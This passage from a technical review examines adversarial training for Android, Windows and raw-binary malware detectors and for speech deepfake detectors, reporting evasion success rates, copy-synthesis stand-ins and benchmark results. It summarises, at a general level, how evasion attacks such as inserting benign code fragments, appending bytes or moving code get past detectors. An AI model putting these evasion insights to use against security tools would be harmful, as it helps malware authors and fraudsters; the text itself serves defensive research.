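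One attacker uses the greedy strategy of Pierazzi and colleagues, which ranks the fragments by how much each contributes to a harmless verdict and adds them in that order. The other uses a policy, a neural network that picks the next fragment based on the file's current features. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, rewarding it each time the detector's malware score falls. The trained policy can then attack malware that was not in its training data.

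The fragments available to an attacker matter more than the strategy for choosing them. McFadden and colleagues ran a separate test in which attackers saw only the detector's verdict and could submit each file 20 times. Choosing fragments at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the greedy strategy and 78.8% for the learned policy. But extra operations help only an attacker who can choose well among them. In a smaller test, expanding the set from 662 operations to the full collection raised the learned policy's success rate from 76.6% to 95.5% but lowered that of a rival attack based on tree search from 51.8% to 34.7%.

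McFadden and colleagues hardened a detector through fifteen rounds of attack and retraining. In each round they trained a fresh policy against the current detector, collected every distinct adversarial example the policy produced while learning, and added these to the detector's training data. With a constant amount of policy training, the number of examples fell from 15,776 in the first round to 82 in the last as the detector improved. Doubling the policy's training every five rounds yielded more examples, including 3,444 in round eleven, but the last round still produced only 221.

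### A new strategy

McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors against each attacker, then tested them against both. The attackers had full access to the hardened detectors, and the test malware came from the two years after the detectors' training period. The table shows attack success rates. SecSVM is an SVM that limits the weight of any one feature, and the last four detectors are neural networks.

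| Detector | Hardened on learned policy: learned attacker | Hardened on learned policy: greedy attacker | Hardened on greedy: learned attacker | Hardened on greedy: greedy attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
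| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Detectors trained against the learned policy could usually also withstand the greedy attacker, which they had never faced, but those trained against the greedy attacker remained vulnerable to the learned policy.

The averages combine two separate failures. On the SVM, greedy training did not work even against the greedy attack. It seemed to work on the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD, where the greedy attacker then succeeded at most 20% of the time, but the learned policy still succeeded at least 77% of the time. HCC is an exception in the other direction, because the greedy attacker still succeeded half the time after HCC was trained against the learned policy.

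McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. The greedy strategy is deterministic and reuses a small group of fragments, so the detector learns to resist those and little else. The policy acts partly at random while it learns, so it produces many variants of each malware sample. This explanation is plausible, but the learned policy is also the stronger attacker, and the experiment doesn't separate diversity from strength. Hardening a detector on randomly chosen fragments, which are diverse but weak, would help separate the two effects.

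The protection also made the detectors worse on unaltered apps. The F1 score combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, the mean F1 was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after greedy training and 74.8 after training on the learned policy. Most of the loss came from three detectors. SecSVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8, DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9 and the SVM from 81.7 to 73.7. The random forest lost 1.5 points and DeepDrebin lost nothing.

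### New operations

In the second experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again using half of the capability set. They then attacked the detectors six times, starting with the same half and adding another 10% of the full set each time. They call this growth "capability drift". The table shows the mean success of the learned attacker.

| Hardened on half the set, using | Attacker has the same half | Attacker has the full set |
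| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Greedy strategy | 49.5% | 96.1% |

The attacker succeeded more often as it regained fragments. The detectors hardened on the learned policy did better at all six stages, but their advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. McFadden and colleagues correctly describe this as better generalization to capability drift, but hardly any protection remained by the last stage. Against the greedy attacker, the two kinds of hardening gave similar protection as the set of fragments grew.

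The 91.3% is best compared with the 9.9% from the first experiment. In both cases the learned attacker had all the fragments and the defender used the same procedure, but the defender trained on every fragment in the first experiment and on only half of them in this one. The detectors were therefore capable of resisting the full set, but they didn't learn to do so from half of it.

A likely reason is that hardening corrects the detector's weights only on features that the training fragments can add. Suppose a detector treats features A and B as strong signs of a harmless app, and the defender's fragments can add A but not B. Retraining lowers the weight on A but not on B, because no training attack adds B. It may even raise the weight on B, as happened with the two-feature detector that moved all its weight to the feature its training attack could not change. A single new fragment that adds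 B could then get a malicious app past the detector.

The withheld fragments were also only mildly new. They were the same kind of operation as the others, and an attacker could collect more like them from other harmless apps. An attacker who could also hide or remove features would have options that no fragment in the study provides.

### Keeping up with new malware

Detectors get worse as apps change, even without deliberate evasion. A common remedy is active learning, in which the new apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence are labeled and added to its training data. McFadden and colleagues did this with 400 apps a month over three years and combined it with hardening in two ways. The first hardened the detector at the start and then updated it on ordinary apps. The second, which they call robust active learning, added a round of hardening on the malware collected in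 each period.

| Training | F1 over three years | Success of attacker with full access | Success of attacker who sees only verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

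Ordinary updates removed some of the protection, but repeated hardening preserved it with almost no loss in F1. Although hardening lowered F1 in the first month, it slightly raised F1 over the three years when the model was not updated.

The very low attack success rates should be read with some caution because the attackers in this test used policies fixed in the original training period. Against detectors hardened once, such an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% in the earlier test of attackers with full access to the hardened detectors. An attacker who retrained against each updated detector would probably succeed more than 0.6% of the time. The capability set also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that repeated hardening works against new malware but does not test it against new operations. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders also need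 to update the operations they train on.

### Training on all feasible changes, and only those

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues developed the training procedure that McFadden and colleagues extended. Their rule is to train on every feasible change and nothing else. They applied it to a detector that reads a report of what a Windows program did in a sandbox, such as which files it opened and which system functions it looked up. The simulated attacker can add entries to any of the report's thirteen categories and replace entries in all but the list of system functions, but it can't remove any.

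A policy trained by reinforcement learning, allowed up to 2,000 changes per report (about twice the number of entries in an average report), evaded the original detector 80.2% of the time. Conventional gradient-based adversarial training reduced that rate only to 71.8%, while fifteen rounds of training on feasible changes reduced it to 1.6%. After those fifteen rounds, accuracy on unaltered reports was 99.1%, compared with 99.0% originally.

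Even this method uses a simplification. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, because building each altered program and running it for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. They kept the entries consistent with one another and checked by hand, on a few running programs, that such edits are possible.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that, if the attacker earns a reward of 1 for each evasion and 0 for each failure, a detector resists a capability set C with probability p exactly when the best possible policy for C earns an average reward of 1 − p. If the best policy evades the detector on 3% of malware, for example, p is 97%. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that any claim of robustness depends on C. Nobody knows whether a trained policy is the best possible one, so the researchers estimate p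 by training a new attacker from scratch after the hardening is finished.

That new attacker chose from the same list of changes, so the test measured resistance to new strategies, not new operations. The threat model includes malware authors, who have their own source code, but it excludes changes to source code and the removal of entries from the report. The Android results suggest that omitting such operations could undo much of the protection, though a detector that reads behavior reports may respond differently from one that reads Drebin features.

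The evidence for training *only* on feasible changes is weaker. Gradient-based training helped very little in this experiment but did no harm. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did not test adding impossible changes to a full set of feasible ones.

### From one kind of file edit to another

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of hand-designed features. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) found that training such a detector on one kind of attack can protect it against others. They used three attacks that keep the program working. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes that never run.

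In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, the same group (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) published a full comparison, attacking the most robust detector from each kind of training. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker could enlarge the file by up to 5% by moving code or appending bytes. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware that each detector catches when it flags 0.1% of harmless files.

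| Trained on | Rewriting | Moving code | Appending bytes | Malware caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Rewriting | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Moving code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Appending bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| Non-working files, scattered bytes | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% |
| Non-working files, blocks of bytes | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

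Training on rewritten instructions did almost nothing against appended bytes, while training on moved code helped somewhat. Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that moving code, like appending bytes, creates a block of bytes that the attacker can tune to look harmless. More tuning during training also gave more protection, which supports their explanation. When the code-moving attack made one pass over each training file, the average success rate of appending bytes fell from 84% to 79%. When it made ten passes, and so had more chances to tune the block, the rate fell to 55%.

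Training on a weak version of the attacker's operation was often enough. Training on a single pass of the code-moving attack cut that attack's success from 90% to 30%, even though the test attack could make 200 passes. Training on files enlarged by 1% also protected against enlargements of 5%. But the training changes had to be chosen to fool the detector. Training on files with moved code and randomly chosen filler reduced attack success only from 90% to 78%, while the guided version reduced it to 13%. Random variety is therefore a poor substitute for a guided search, at least on raw bytes, so diversity alone is less likely to explain the Android results.

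Lucas and colleagues also tried operations that were missing from training, such as renaming and adding sections of the file. The detector trained on all three attacks had a robust accuracy of 49%, compared with 23% for the original detector. This is better than the near-total failure on Android, perhaps because adding a section changes the bytes much as appending to the file does. However, most of the new operations occasionally broke the program, so some of the test files may not have been working malware.

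The last two rows of the table show results from training on stand-in attacks that do not preserve the program's function. These attacks overwrite influential bytes with the values that most mislead the detector. Training with these bytes scattered through the file gave weak protection and made the detector miss much more ordinary malware. Training with them grouped into one to five blocks gave the best worst-case result in the table, better than training on all three real attacks, and took about one-sixteenth of the computing time. Tong and colleagues' tests with other attacks showed a similar pattern, with training on altered feature vectors giving better protection than training on EvadeML. In both cases, a stand-in that ignored some real constraints prepared the detector for a wider range of attacks than real attacks did, which counts against a strict rule of training only on feasible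 changes.

A defender may be able to prepare for operations nobody has listed by training on a simplified attack that can overwrite any part of a file. Such an attack may imitate the effects of many operations, including ones the defender hasn't thought of, whereas a list of code fragments covers only the features those fragments can change.

The comparison favors the block method in some respects, though. Lucas and colleagues designed the blocks to resemble the effects of moving code and appending bytes, so the design drew on the test attacks even though the training did not include them. They also hid random parts of the input during training and allowed up to three passes over the data instead of one, and either change could account for some of the gain. Finally, they trained 375 versions and picked the best one using the same three attacks and 100 malware files that appear in the results,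 so that version's worst-case attack success of 17% is probably lower than it would be against an attack not used in the selection.

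## Can resynthesized speech stand in for a voice-cloning system?

A text-to-speech system first uses the text to predict a spectrogram, a table of the speech's energy in each frequency band at each moment. A voice-conversion system starts from a recording of someone else and changes the features that identify the speaker. In both cases, a vocoder usually produces the final waveform.

The spectrogram leaves out phase, which is how the waves at different frequencies line up, so the vocoder has to fill it in. Nguyen-Le, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues list the traces this leaves in *AFSS* (2026): overly smooth spectral detail, inconsistent phase and missing natural micro-variations. Similar traces should appear in copy synthesis, which makes training fakes by passing genuine speech through a vocoder.

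Copy synthesis lacks the mistakes that a voice-cloning system's earlier modules make, such as unnatural rhythm or intonation. Training on it can therefore prepare a detector for the full system only if the vocoder's traces are enough to identify the speech as fake.

### Four versions of one training set

Wang and Yamagishi tested this with the 2,580 genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 training set. They passed each one through four vocoders, which gave 10,320 fakes. They used only vocoders that generate many waveform samples at once, because some that generate one at a time run more than 100 times slower than real time. The standard training set has the same genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes from complete systems.

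They made four versions of the resynthesized set, each with the vocoders prepared differently. The detector was wav2vec 2.0, a large network pretrained on unlabeled speech, followed by a small classifier. The table shows the detector's EER on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of more than 50 celebrities and politicians, and its pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for all eight test sets.

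| Fakes used in training | Vocoders trained on | In-the-Wild | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete systems | – | 26.65% | 14.24% |
| Version 1, resampled | Other speech | 41.06% | 36.57% |
| Version 2 | Other speech | 36.46% | 39.95% |
| Version 3 | The ASVspoof recordings | 22.26% | 19.39% |
| Version 4 | Other speech, then the ASVspoof recordings | 19.45% | 16.35% |

The vocoders worked much better as stand-ins after training on the recordings they were going to copy. Without this training, a vocoder probably makes extra errors on unfamiliar recording conditions, and the detector learns to look for those errors, which a real attack may not contain.

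Resampling can cause a similar problem. The vocoders in version 1 worked at 24,000 samples per second, so Wang and Yamagishi had to convert the recordings up from 16,000 and back down afterwards. Version 1 had a higher EER than version 2 on every individual test set. But its pooled EER was lower, probably because version 2's scores shifted more from one test set to another, so no single threshold suited them all.

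The two versions also used different vocoders, so Wang and Yamagishi repeated the comparison with HiFiGAN, a common vocoder, at both sampling rates. Pooled EER was 42.16% with resampling and 36.99% without it, although on In-the-Wild the EER was lower with resampling. Resampling probably hurts detection, but both detectors were poor, and a single vocoder seems too narrow a stand-in at either sampling rate.

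### Comparing a recording with its copy

A resynthesized recording has the same speaker, words and timing as the original. Wang and Yamagishi used this in a contrastive loss, which trains the detector to give genuine recordings similar internal features and to separate them from the fakes. Each training batch contains one genuine recording, a distorted copy of it, and four vocoded versions of each, which makes two genuine and eight fake items. For a genuine item x and its genuine partner p, the loss is

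$$-\log\frac{\exp f(x,p)}{\sum_{z\neq x}\exp f(x,z)}$$

The sum runs over the other nine items in the batch. The function f takes the cosine similarity between two items' features at each moment, averages it over time, and divides by 0.07. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between the two genuine items and 0.8 between x and each of the eight fakes. The fraction is then about 0.34 and the loss is 1.07. If training lowers the similarity between x and each fake to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03.

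A corresponding loss draws the fakes toward one another. Wang and Yamagishi added both losses to the usual classification loss. Because the clips line up moment by moment, the detector can't lower the loss by learning who is speaking or what they say, and the most useful difference left is the vocoder's trace.

The next table compares two detectors trained with this loss and with RawBoost, which adds noise and distortion to the waveform. One learned from the standard fakes and the other from version 4, with each genuine recording and its copies in the same batch.

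| Test set | Standard fakes | Resynthesized speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.21% | 2.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA, silence trimmed | 9.00% | 3.79% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 3.30% | 17.90% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA, silence trimmed | 26.98% | 14.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 4.12% | 5.04% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF, silence trimmed | 16.85% | 7.78% |
| WaveFake | 24.62% | 2.50% |
| In-the-Wild | 17.07% | 7.55% |
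| Pooled | 13.68% | 11.27% |

The In-the-Wild result is the best evidence that the protection carries over, because the fakes in that dataset came from the internet and not from the researchers' vocoders. The WaveFake result is less relevant because WaveFake consists of vocoded speech, so it tests whether training on some vocoders protects against others.

Part of the advantage comes from the contrastive loss and from pairing, which isn't possible with the standard set because it has no matching copies. Without pairing, the resynthesized set had an EER of 9.37% on In-the-Wild, still far below 17.07%. Without the contrastive loss, the two training sets had almost the same pooled EER, 13.12% for the standard fakes and 13.13% for resynthesized speech.

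### Silence as a giveaway

Training on resynthesized speech compared worst with training on the standard fakes on ASVspoof 2021 LA, where the detectors' EERs were 17.90% and 3.30%, respectively. Wang and Yamagishi suspect that the standard detector was relying on silence. In the ASVspoof data, genuine and fake recordings tend to have different amounts of silence at the beginning and end. A detector can learn this difference from the standard fakes but not from resynthesized recordings, which have the same silences as their originals.

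Trimming the silence reversed the ranking. The standard detector's EER rose from 3.30% to 26.98%, while the EER of the detector trained on resynthesized speech fell to 14.57%. An attacker can trim a recording in seconds, so the 3.30% figure greatly overstates the standard detector's security.

The resynthesized detector probably did so badly at first because this test set contains speech compressed for phone networks. Silence doesn't explain that result. When Wang and Yamagishi replaced RawBoost with ordinary audio compression in training, the detector's EER fell from 17.90% to 10.56%. With compression, RawBoost and frequency filtering together, it fell to 9.07%, compared with 1.95% for the detector trained on standard fakes. On the test set with silence trimmed, the resynthesized detector did better, at 10.54% compared with 15.85%.

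The detector also handled some types of vocoder missing from its training set better than others. It did worse on fakes from vocoders that generate audio one sample at a time, but did well on fakes from older vocoders based on signal processing.

### The detector has to know speech already

Resynthesized speech was a very poor stand-in for a voice-cloning system when the detector had no pretrained front end. AASIST, a small network that takes the raw waveform as input, had an EER of 1.54% on ASVspoof 2019 after training on the standard fakes and 39.79% after training on version 4. Its pooled EER rose from 25.10% to 48.41%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second small detector, which uses hand-designed frequency features, also ended up near 50%.

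Both small detectors reached a training loss of zero, so they had learned to separate the genuine recordings from the copies, but what they learned didn't help them detect other fakes. Wang and Yamagishi suggest that such detectors pick up high-frequency details peculiar to the training set, while pretrained networks rely more on the lower frequencies, but they leave the cause open. As with the two Drebin detectors, the same stand-in can help one model and harm another.

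### Nine thousand hours of the same vocoders

Copy synthesis takes little effort, so a defender can produce a great deal of it. In *Can Large-Scale Vocoded Spoofed Data Improve Speech Spoofing Countermeasure*, Wang and Yamagishi (2024) passed 2,360 hours of speech from 5,994 speakers through the same four vocoders. This gave 9,440 hours of fakes, nearly a thousand times as much as in the earlier study.

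They first used these recordings without labels to continue pretraining the front end, then trained the detector on the small resynthesized set as before. Pooled EER fell from 11.13% to 10.54%, and EER on In-the-Wild fell from 6.78% to 5.84%. The gains were larger when the detector's input was the difference between the front end's features before and after this extra pretraining, which brought pooled EER to 9.07% and EER on In-the-Wild to 4.07%.

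Training the detector itself on the large set had mixed results. For one detector, EER on the trimmed ASVspoof 2021 LA set fell from 14.97% to 9.53%, perhaps because the new source recordings had gone through similar phone compression. But its EER on WaveFake rose from 1.30% to 24.17%, and its pooled EER rose from 9.98% to 12.26%.

Small differences in these figures don't mean much. The baseline in this study repeated the best configuration from the first study, but its EER on WaveFake was 7.33% instead of 2.50%, even though both figures average three runs. The improvement from 6.78% to 5.84% on In-the-Wild could therefore easily be chance. A thousandfold increase in data from the same four vocoders produced little clear improvement, much as extra altered feature vectors did little for the Windows malware detector.

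### Retraining one synthesizer

An attacker can change the traces in a fake by retraining an existing system. In *Spoofing Attack Augmentation*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the text-to-speech system VITS four times. The second version used 40 frequency bands instead of 80, the third used different training recordings, and the fourth differed from the first only in the random numbers that set its starting parameters. They trained detectors on fakes from one version and tested them on fakes from the others.

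| Detector | Highest EER on the same version | Highest EER on another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RawNet2 | 0.13% | 18.00% |
| AASIST | 0% | 2.43% |
| AASIST with a pretrained front end | 0% | 1.37% |

Even the change in random numbers worsened the performance of RawNet2, an older network that reads raw waveforms. Its EER was 7.93% when trained on the first version and tested on the fourth, and 12.60% in the opposite direction. The other two detectors stayed below 3%, including in further tests that varied the rhythm and sound of the generated speech.

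Training on three versions together reduced RawNet2's EER on the fourth to 2.2%, compared with 6.17% to 13.27% after training on any one of the three. For the other detectors, it reduced nearly every EER to zero. Retraining a synthesizer with small changes, which Ge and colleagues call attack augmentation, is therefore a simple way to make a stand-in cover a wider range of attacks. They tested only fakes from VITS, so their results don't show whether the method helps against a different synthesizer.

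### Converting a voice into itself

Copy synthesis can also include voice conversion, the stage of the attack before waveform generation. Nguyen-Le and colleagues added self-conversion, in which a voice-conversion system converts a recording into the same speaker's voice. The system needs a second recording as its target, so they make one by distorting the original or changing its pitch or tempo. The result has traces of both the conversion and the waveform generation, but the speaker and the words stay the same. Like the researchers who make image forgeries by hand from genuine photographs, they don't need a collection of existing fakes.

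They combined self-conversion with copy synthesis, using the same four types of vocoder and the genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019. They also weighted fakes more heavily than genuine speech in the loss and put equal numbers of each in every batch. The table compares their detector with Wang and Yamagishi's 9,000-hour model and with a Conformer network trained on the standard ASVspoof 2019 fakes.

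| Test set | Self-conversion and vocoders | Vocoders only, 9,000 hours | Standard fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 2.72% | 1.91% | 0.44% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 10.02% | 15.92% | 1.67% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA, silence trimmed | 12.35% | 14.97% | 12.19% |
| In-the-Wild | 2.70% | 6.10% | 8.52% |
| WaveFake | 1.23% | 1.30% | 18.82% |

Training on the stand-in again gave the best results on recordings from outside the ASVspoof series, and training on the standard fakes again lost its large advantage on ASVspoof 2021 once the silence was removed. Not all of the improvement on In-the-Wild comes from the new kind of fake. With ordinary weights and random batches, the EER was 4.08%. Self-conversion may explain much of the drop from 6.10% to 4.08%, but the two detectors' training also differed in other ways.

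### Variety or volume?

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), Huang, Mao and Qian varied the number of training generators from 1 to 16 and the number of fakes from each, then tested the detectors on ten other data sets. Six of the 16 generators were vocoders doing copy synthesis, and the others were complete text-to-speech or voice-conversion systems. Training on 2,500 fakes from each of the 16 generators performed best overall, and much better than training on 40,000 fakes from one generator. Varying the source of the genuine recordings helped in the same way.

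Adding sources of genuine speech consistently lowered the EER but could reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. Using more generators raised accuracy at a fixed threshold but affected the EER less consistently, so a bank that must choose its threshold in advance needs variety in both.

Huang and colleagues found that a combination of the two error measures follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of sources or generators reduces the error by roughly the same proportion. They fitted it to only four settings for sources and five for generators, so it is a weak basis for predicting the error with a hundred generators. They also don't report vocoders separately, so it is unclear whether a new vocoder helps as much as a new complete system.

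Combining existing data sets is less reliable than adding generators to one's own. When Huang and colleagues expanded their training data from six data sets to eight, the average EER fell from 6.45% to 4.37%, but the EER on one Chinese test set rose from 12.57% to 16.18%. They attribute the rise to the largest data sets dominating the training. When they used at most 500 fakes from each combination of source and generator, they got an average EER of 2.77% with about 200 hours of speech, compared with 3.29% with all 6,400 hours.

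Dao, Matrouf and colleagues found a larger setback in *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026). They trained a detector on ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition of the competition, and then on ASVspoof 5 and ASVspoof 2019 together. Adding ASVspoof 2019 lowered the EER on In-the-Wild from 4.31% to 2.27% and improved results on the trimmed 2021 test sets, but it raised the EER on ASVspoof 5 itself from 4.64% to 8.72%.

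The detector's internal features formed a separate cluster for each data set, a sign that it had learned to recognize which data set a recording came from. Dao and colleagues added a second classifier that predicts the data set, and trained the front end to make those predictions fail. This reduced the average EER over four test sets from 6.11% to 4.88%, but the EER on ASVspoof 5 was still 7.97%. When they strengthened this training until the clusters disappeared, performance got worse, perhaps because some of the information that identifies a data set also helps to identify fakes.

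### ASVspoof 5 and the newest detectors

Wang and colleagues tried to remove from ASVspoof 5 the shortcuts that made earlier editions too easy. They reduced the differences between genuine and fake recordings in loudness, total length and the silence at either end. They also replaced studio recordings of about 100 speakers with home recordings of about 2,000. Eight algorithms produced the training fakes, eight others produced the development fakes, and another sixteen produced the test fakes. Some of the test fakes include adversarial changes meant to fool detectors, and the test recordings also underwent lossy compression.

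This test was hard at first. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) describes an entry that did very well on the development fakes but, when limited to the official training data, had an equal error rate of 20.45% on the test fakes. It did worst on an adversarial attack and on MaryTTS, an older synthesizer, so the newest synthesizers are not always the hardest to detect.

Detectors have since become much more accurate. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), by Lin, Wang and colleagues, reports a pooled EER of 1.454% across fourteen test sets, the lowest on the public leaderboard *Speech DF Arena* (2025) at the time. The training data include speech from complete synthesizers and copy-synthesized speech from vocoders and neural codecs, which compress audio using a neural network. The table shows how the EER changed as the developers extended the training. The last two rows are alternatives.

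| Training | Pooled | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourteen fake-speech data sets, merged | 7.16% | 19.65% | 1.45% |
| Plus equal numbers from each generator | 6.46% | 17.84% | 1.17% |
| Plus more genuine speech | 5.44% | 13.63% | 1.24% |
| Plus RawBoost only | 5.90% | 17.81% | 1.19% |
| Plus a wide range of distortions | 1.45% | 1.41% | 1.32% |

The distortions include background noise, room echo, narrow frequency bands, nine kinds of compression and lost data packets. They reduced the EER on ASVspoof 5 from 13.63% to 1.41% without adding any new synthesizers. Much of the error that seemed to come from unseen attacks therefore came from unseen transmission conditions. The distortions made no real difference on In-the-Wild, where merging the data sets had already brought the EER down to 1.45%.

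These results only partly test performance on unseen attacks, because the training data include the official training portions of several of the fourteen benchmarks. Those benchmarks include ASVspoof 5, although its test fakes come from different algorithms, but not In-the-Wild. The pretrained front end remained essential, as it was in 2023. AASIST, which has no such front end, had a pooled EER of 15.67% after the same training.

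*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (November 2026) reported an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. The lowest rate in the original competition was more than 18 times as high. Many competition entries used only the official training data, so the gap reflects two years of additional data as well as better methods.

### The coverage-debt argument

In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025), Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz argue that no amount of training data will make such detectors reliable in the open world. A recording depends on the device, the room, the compression, the platform, the speaking style, the language, the accent and the synthesizer. If a detector needs n examples of every combination, the total is

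$$n\,k_1 k_2\cdots k_8$$

where k<sub>1</sub> is the number of possible devices, k<sub>2</sub> the number of possible rooms, and so on through the list. With ten settings for each of the eight factors, there are 100 million combinations, and an eleventh synthesizer adds 10 million more. Defenders collect data one set at a time, so the uncovered part keeps growing. Berisha and colleagues call this gap coverage debt. They add that attackers will look for the uncovered combinations, which makes the worst case more important than the average.

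Their evidence is a reanalysis of tests that pair nine collections of genuine speech with more than 160 sets of fakes from 2019 to 2024. The detector was the strongest of three in the original study, and its training included vocoded speech. Its errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022, and much higher for 2024. It also did worse on speech from meetings, interviews and social media than on people reading aloud. They also point to the 2021 competition, where the leading system's error fell for 42 days and then jumped above its starting level when the organizers introduced the final test data.

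The formula is correct only if a detector learns nothing about one combination of distortion, speaker and synthesizer from the others. Teffic-Audio's results are evidence against this. Its training applied distortions to about half the recordings, one or two at a time, and so covered only a small fraction of the combinations. The detector still had an EER of 1.41% on sixteen new attacks under various kinds of compression. Wang and Yamagishi's detector was trained on only four vocoders and 20 speakers, but it did far better than chance on internet recordings of other people.

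Berisha and colleagues anticipate this point and say that other speech technologies generalize because human speech has a stable structure, while the differences between real and synthetic speech are inconsistent and shrinking. The results only partly support this claim. The rise in errors for 2024 shows that one detector was out of date, not that a detector with broader training would have failed. The later fakes probably also differ in kind, since the newer collections include speech made with neural codecs.

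The nine commercial systems that Huang and colleagues tested are a better check, because their detectors weren't trained on any of them. The largest detector caught 96% of the fakes on average, but only 87% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3 and 86% of those from ElevenLabs. A smaller version caught 92% from ElevenLabs but just 56% from Qwen3. An attacker who can choose among the nine would pick the system whose fakes are caught least often, as Berisha and colleagues warn. The test used only fake recordings, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

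Berisha and colleagues also argue that no amount of training data could eliminate detection errors. As synthesis improves and phone lines degrade genuine speech, some real and fake recordings will become indistinguishable, so every detector must have a minimum error rate above zero. This is plausible, but they do not estimate the minimum. An EER of 0.14% suggests that it is very low for ASVspoof 5, which uses audiobook readings, but it could be much higher for noisy phone calls.

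Training on multiple corpora made some results worse, which supports their view that simply adding data is unreliable. But "won't generalize" is too strong for detectors that now catch most fakes from systems they never trained on. Their advice to use detectors to flag suspicious calls for further checks, not to approve payments, doesn't depend on that claim. If ten of a bank's 100,000 daily calls are fake, a detector with a 1.4% error rate would flag about 1,400 genuine callers to catch those ten.

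Berisha and colleagues also argue that malware detectors have an easier task because programs must obey the rules of an operating system. The Android results make this doubtful, since attackers using new code fragments got past hardened detectors more than 90% of the time.

### When a codec replaces the vocoder

Many recent synthesizers use a neural codec instead of a conventional vocoder. The codec's encoder turns speech into a short sequence of codes, and its decoder turns the codes back into speech. A language model can learn to predict the codes directly from text, and the decoder then turns the predicted codes into speech.

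Detectors trained on older attacks do badly on speech resynthesized by codecs. *CodecFake* (2024) passed genuine recordings through various codecs and tested detectors trained on ASVspoof data. The detectors' equal error rates were usually above 30%. Training on codec speech helped mostly against the same codec or closely related ones, but training on speech from one codec, SpeechTokenizer, worked against most of the others.

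The obvious remedy is to repeat copy synthesis with codecs. Chen, Du and colleagues did this on a large scale in *CodecFake+* (2025), training detectors on copies made with 31 codecs and testing them on fakes from 17 complete speech generators. The copies worked well as training data, and the type of decoder was one of the main influences on the traces left in the audio. A detector trained on data balanced across decoder types did better than detectors trained only on fakes from complete generators. A varied set of copies can therefore be a better training set than a narrow set of real attacks, as it was for some of the malware detectors.

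Codecs create a problem that vocoders mostly do not, because people also use them to compress genuine speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that the same codec copy could count as genuine or fake, depending on its purpose. A detector that treats every codec trace as a sign of forgery may reject a real caller whose phone service uses a neural codec. Teffic-Audio's training labels codec copies as fake, but it also applies a neural codec called Encodec as one of the distortions that leave a genuine recording's label unchanged. After the developers added the full range of distortions, the EER on a test set of codec copies rose from 0.24% to 0.75%.

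The 2026 study proposes pairing each recording with a codec-compressed copy and training the detector to treat the two alike, while still teaching it to catch speech from complete generators. This reverses Wang and Yamagishi's contrastive loss, which pushes a recording and its copy apart. A detector that must ignore the decoder's trace has to identify fakes by errors in the codes the language model predicted. Codec copies of genuine speech contain none of those errors, so the defender would again need fakes from complete systems.

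## Can hand-made forgeries teach a detector to spot deepfakes and masks?

Face-swap software usually finds the face in a video frame, generates a new face, and blends it into the frame. Programs differ most in how they generate the new face, and a detector trained on one program's videos tends to learn that program's flaws. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) reports that the image classifier Xception, trained on videos from a program called DeepFakes, had an AUC of 99.4% on that program's videos and 49.1% on videos from another program, FaceSwap. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

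The Face X-ray method looks for the blending step, which most of these programs share. A photograph's sensor noise and compression marks are fairly uniform across the picture. In a blended picture, they change where the new face meets the old background. If M is a mask that runs from 0 in the background to 1 in the face, each pixel of the forgery is

$$I = M F + (1-M)\,G$$

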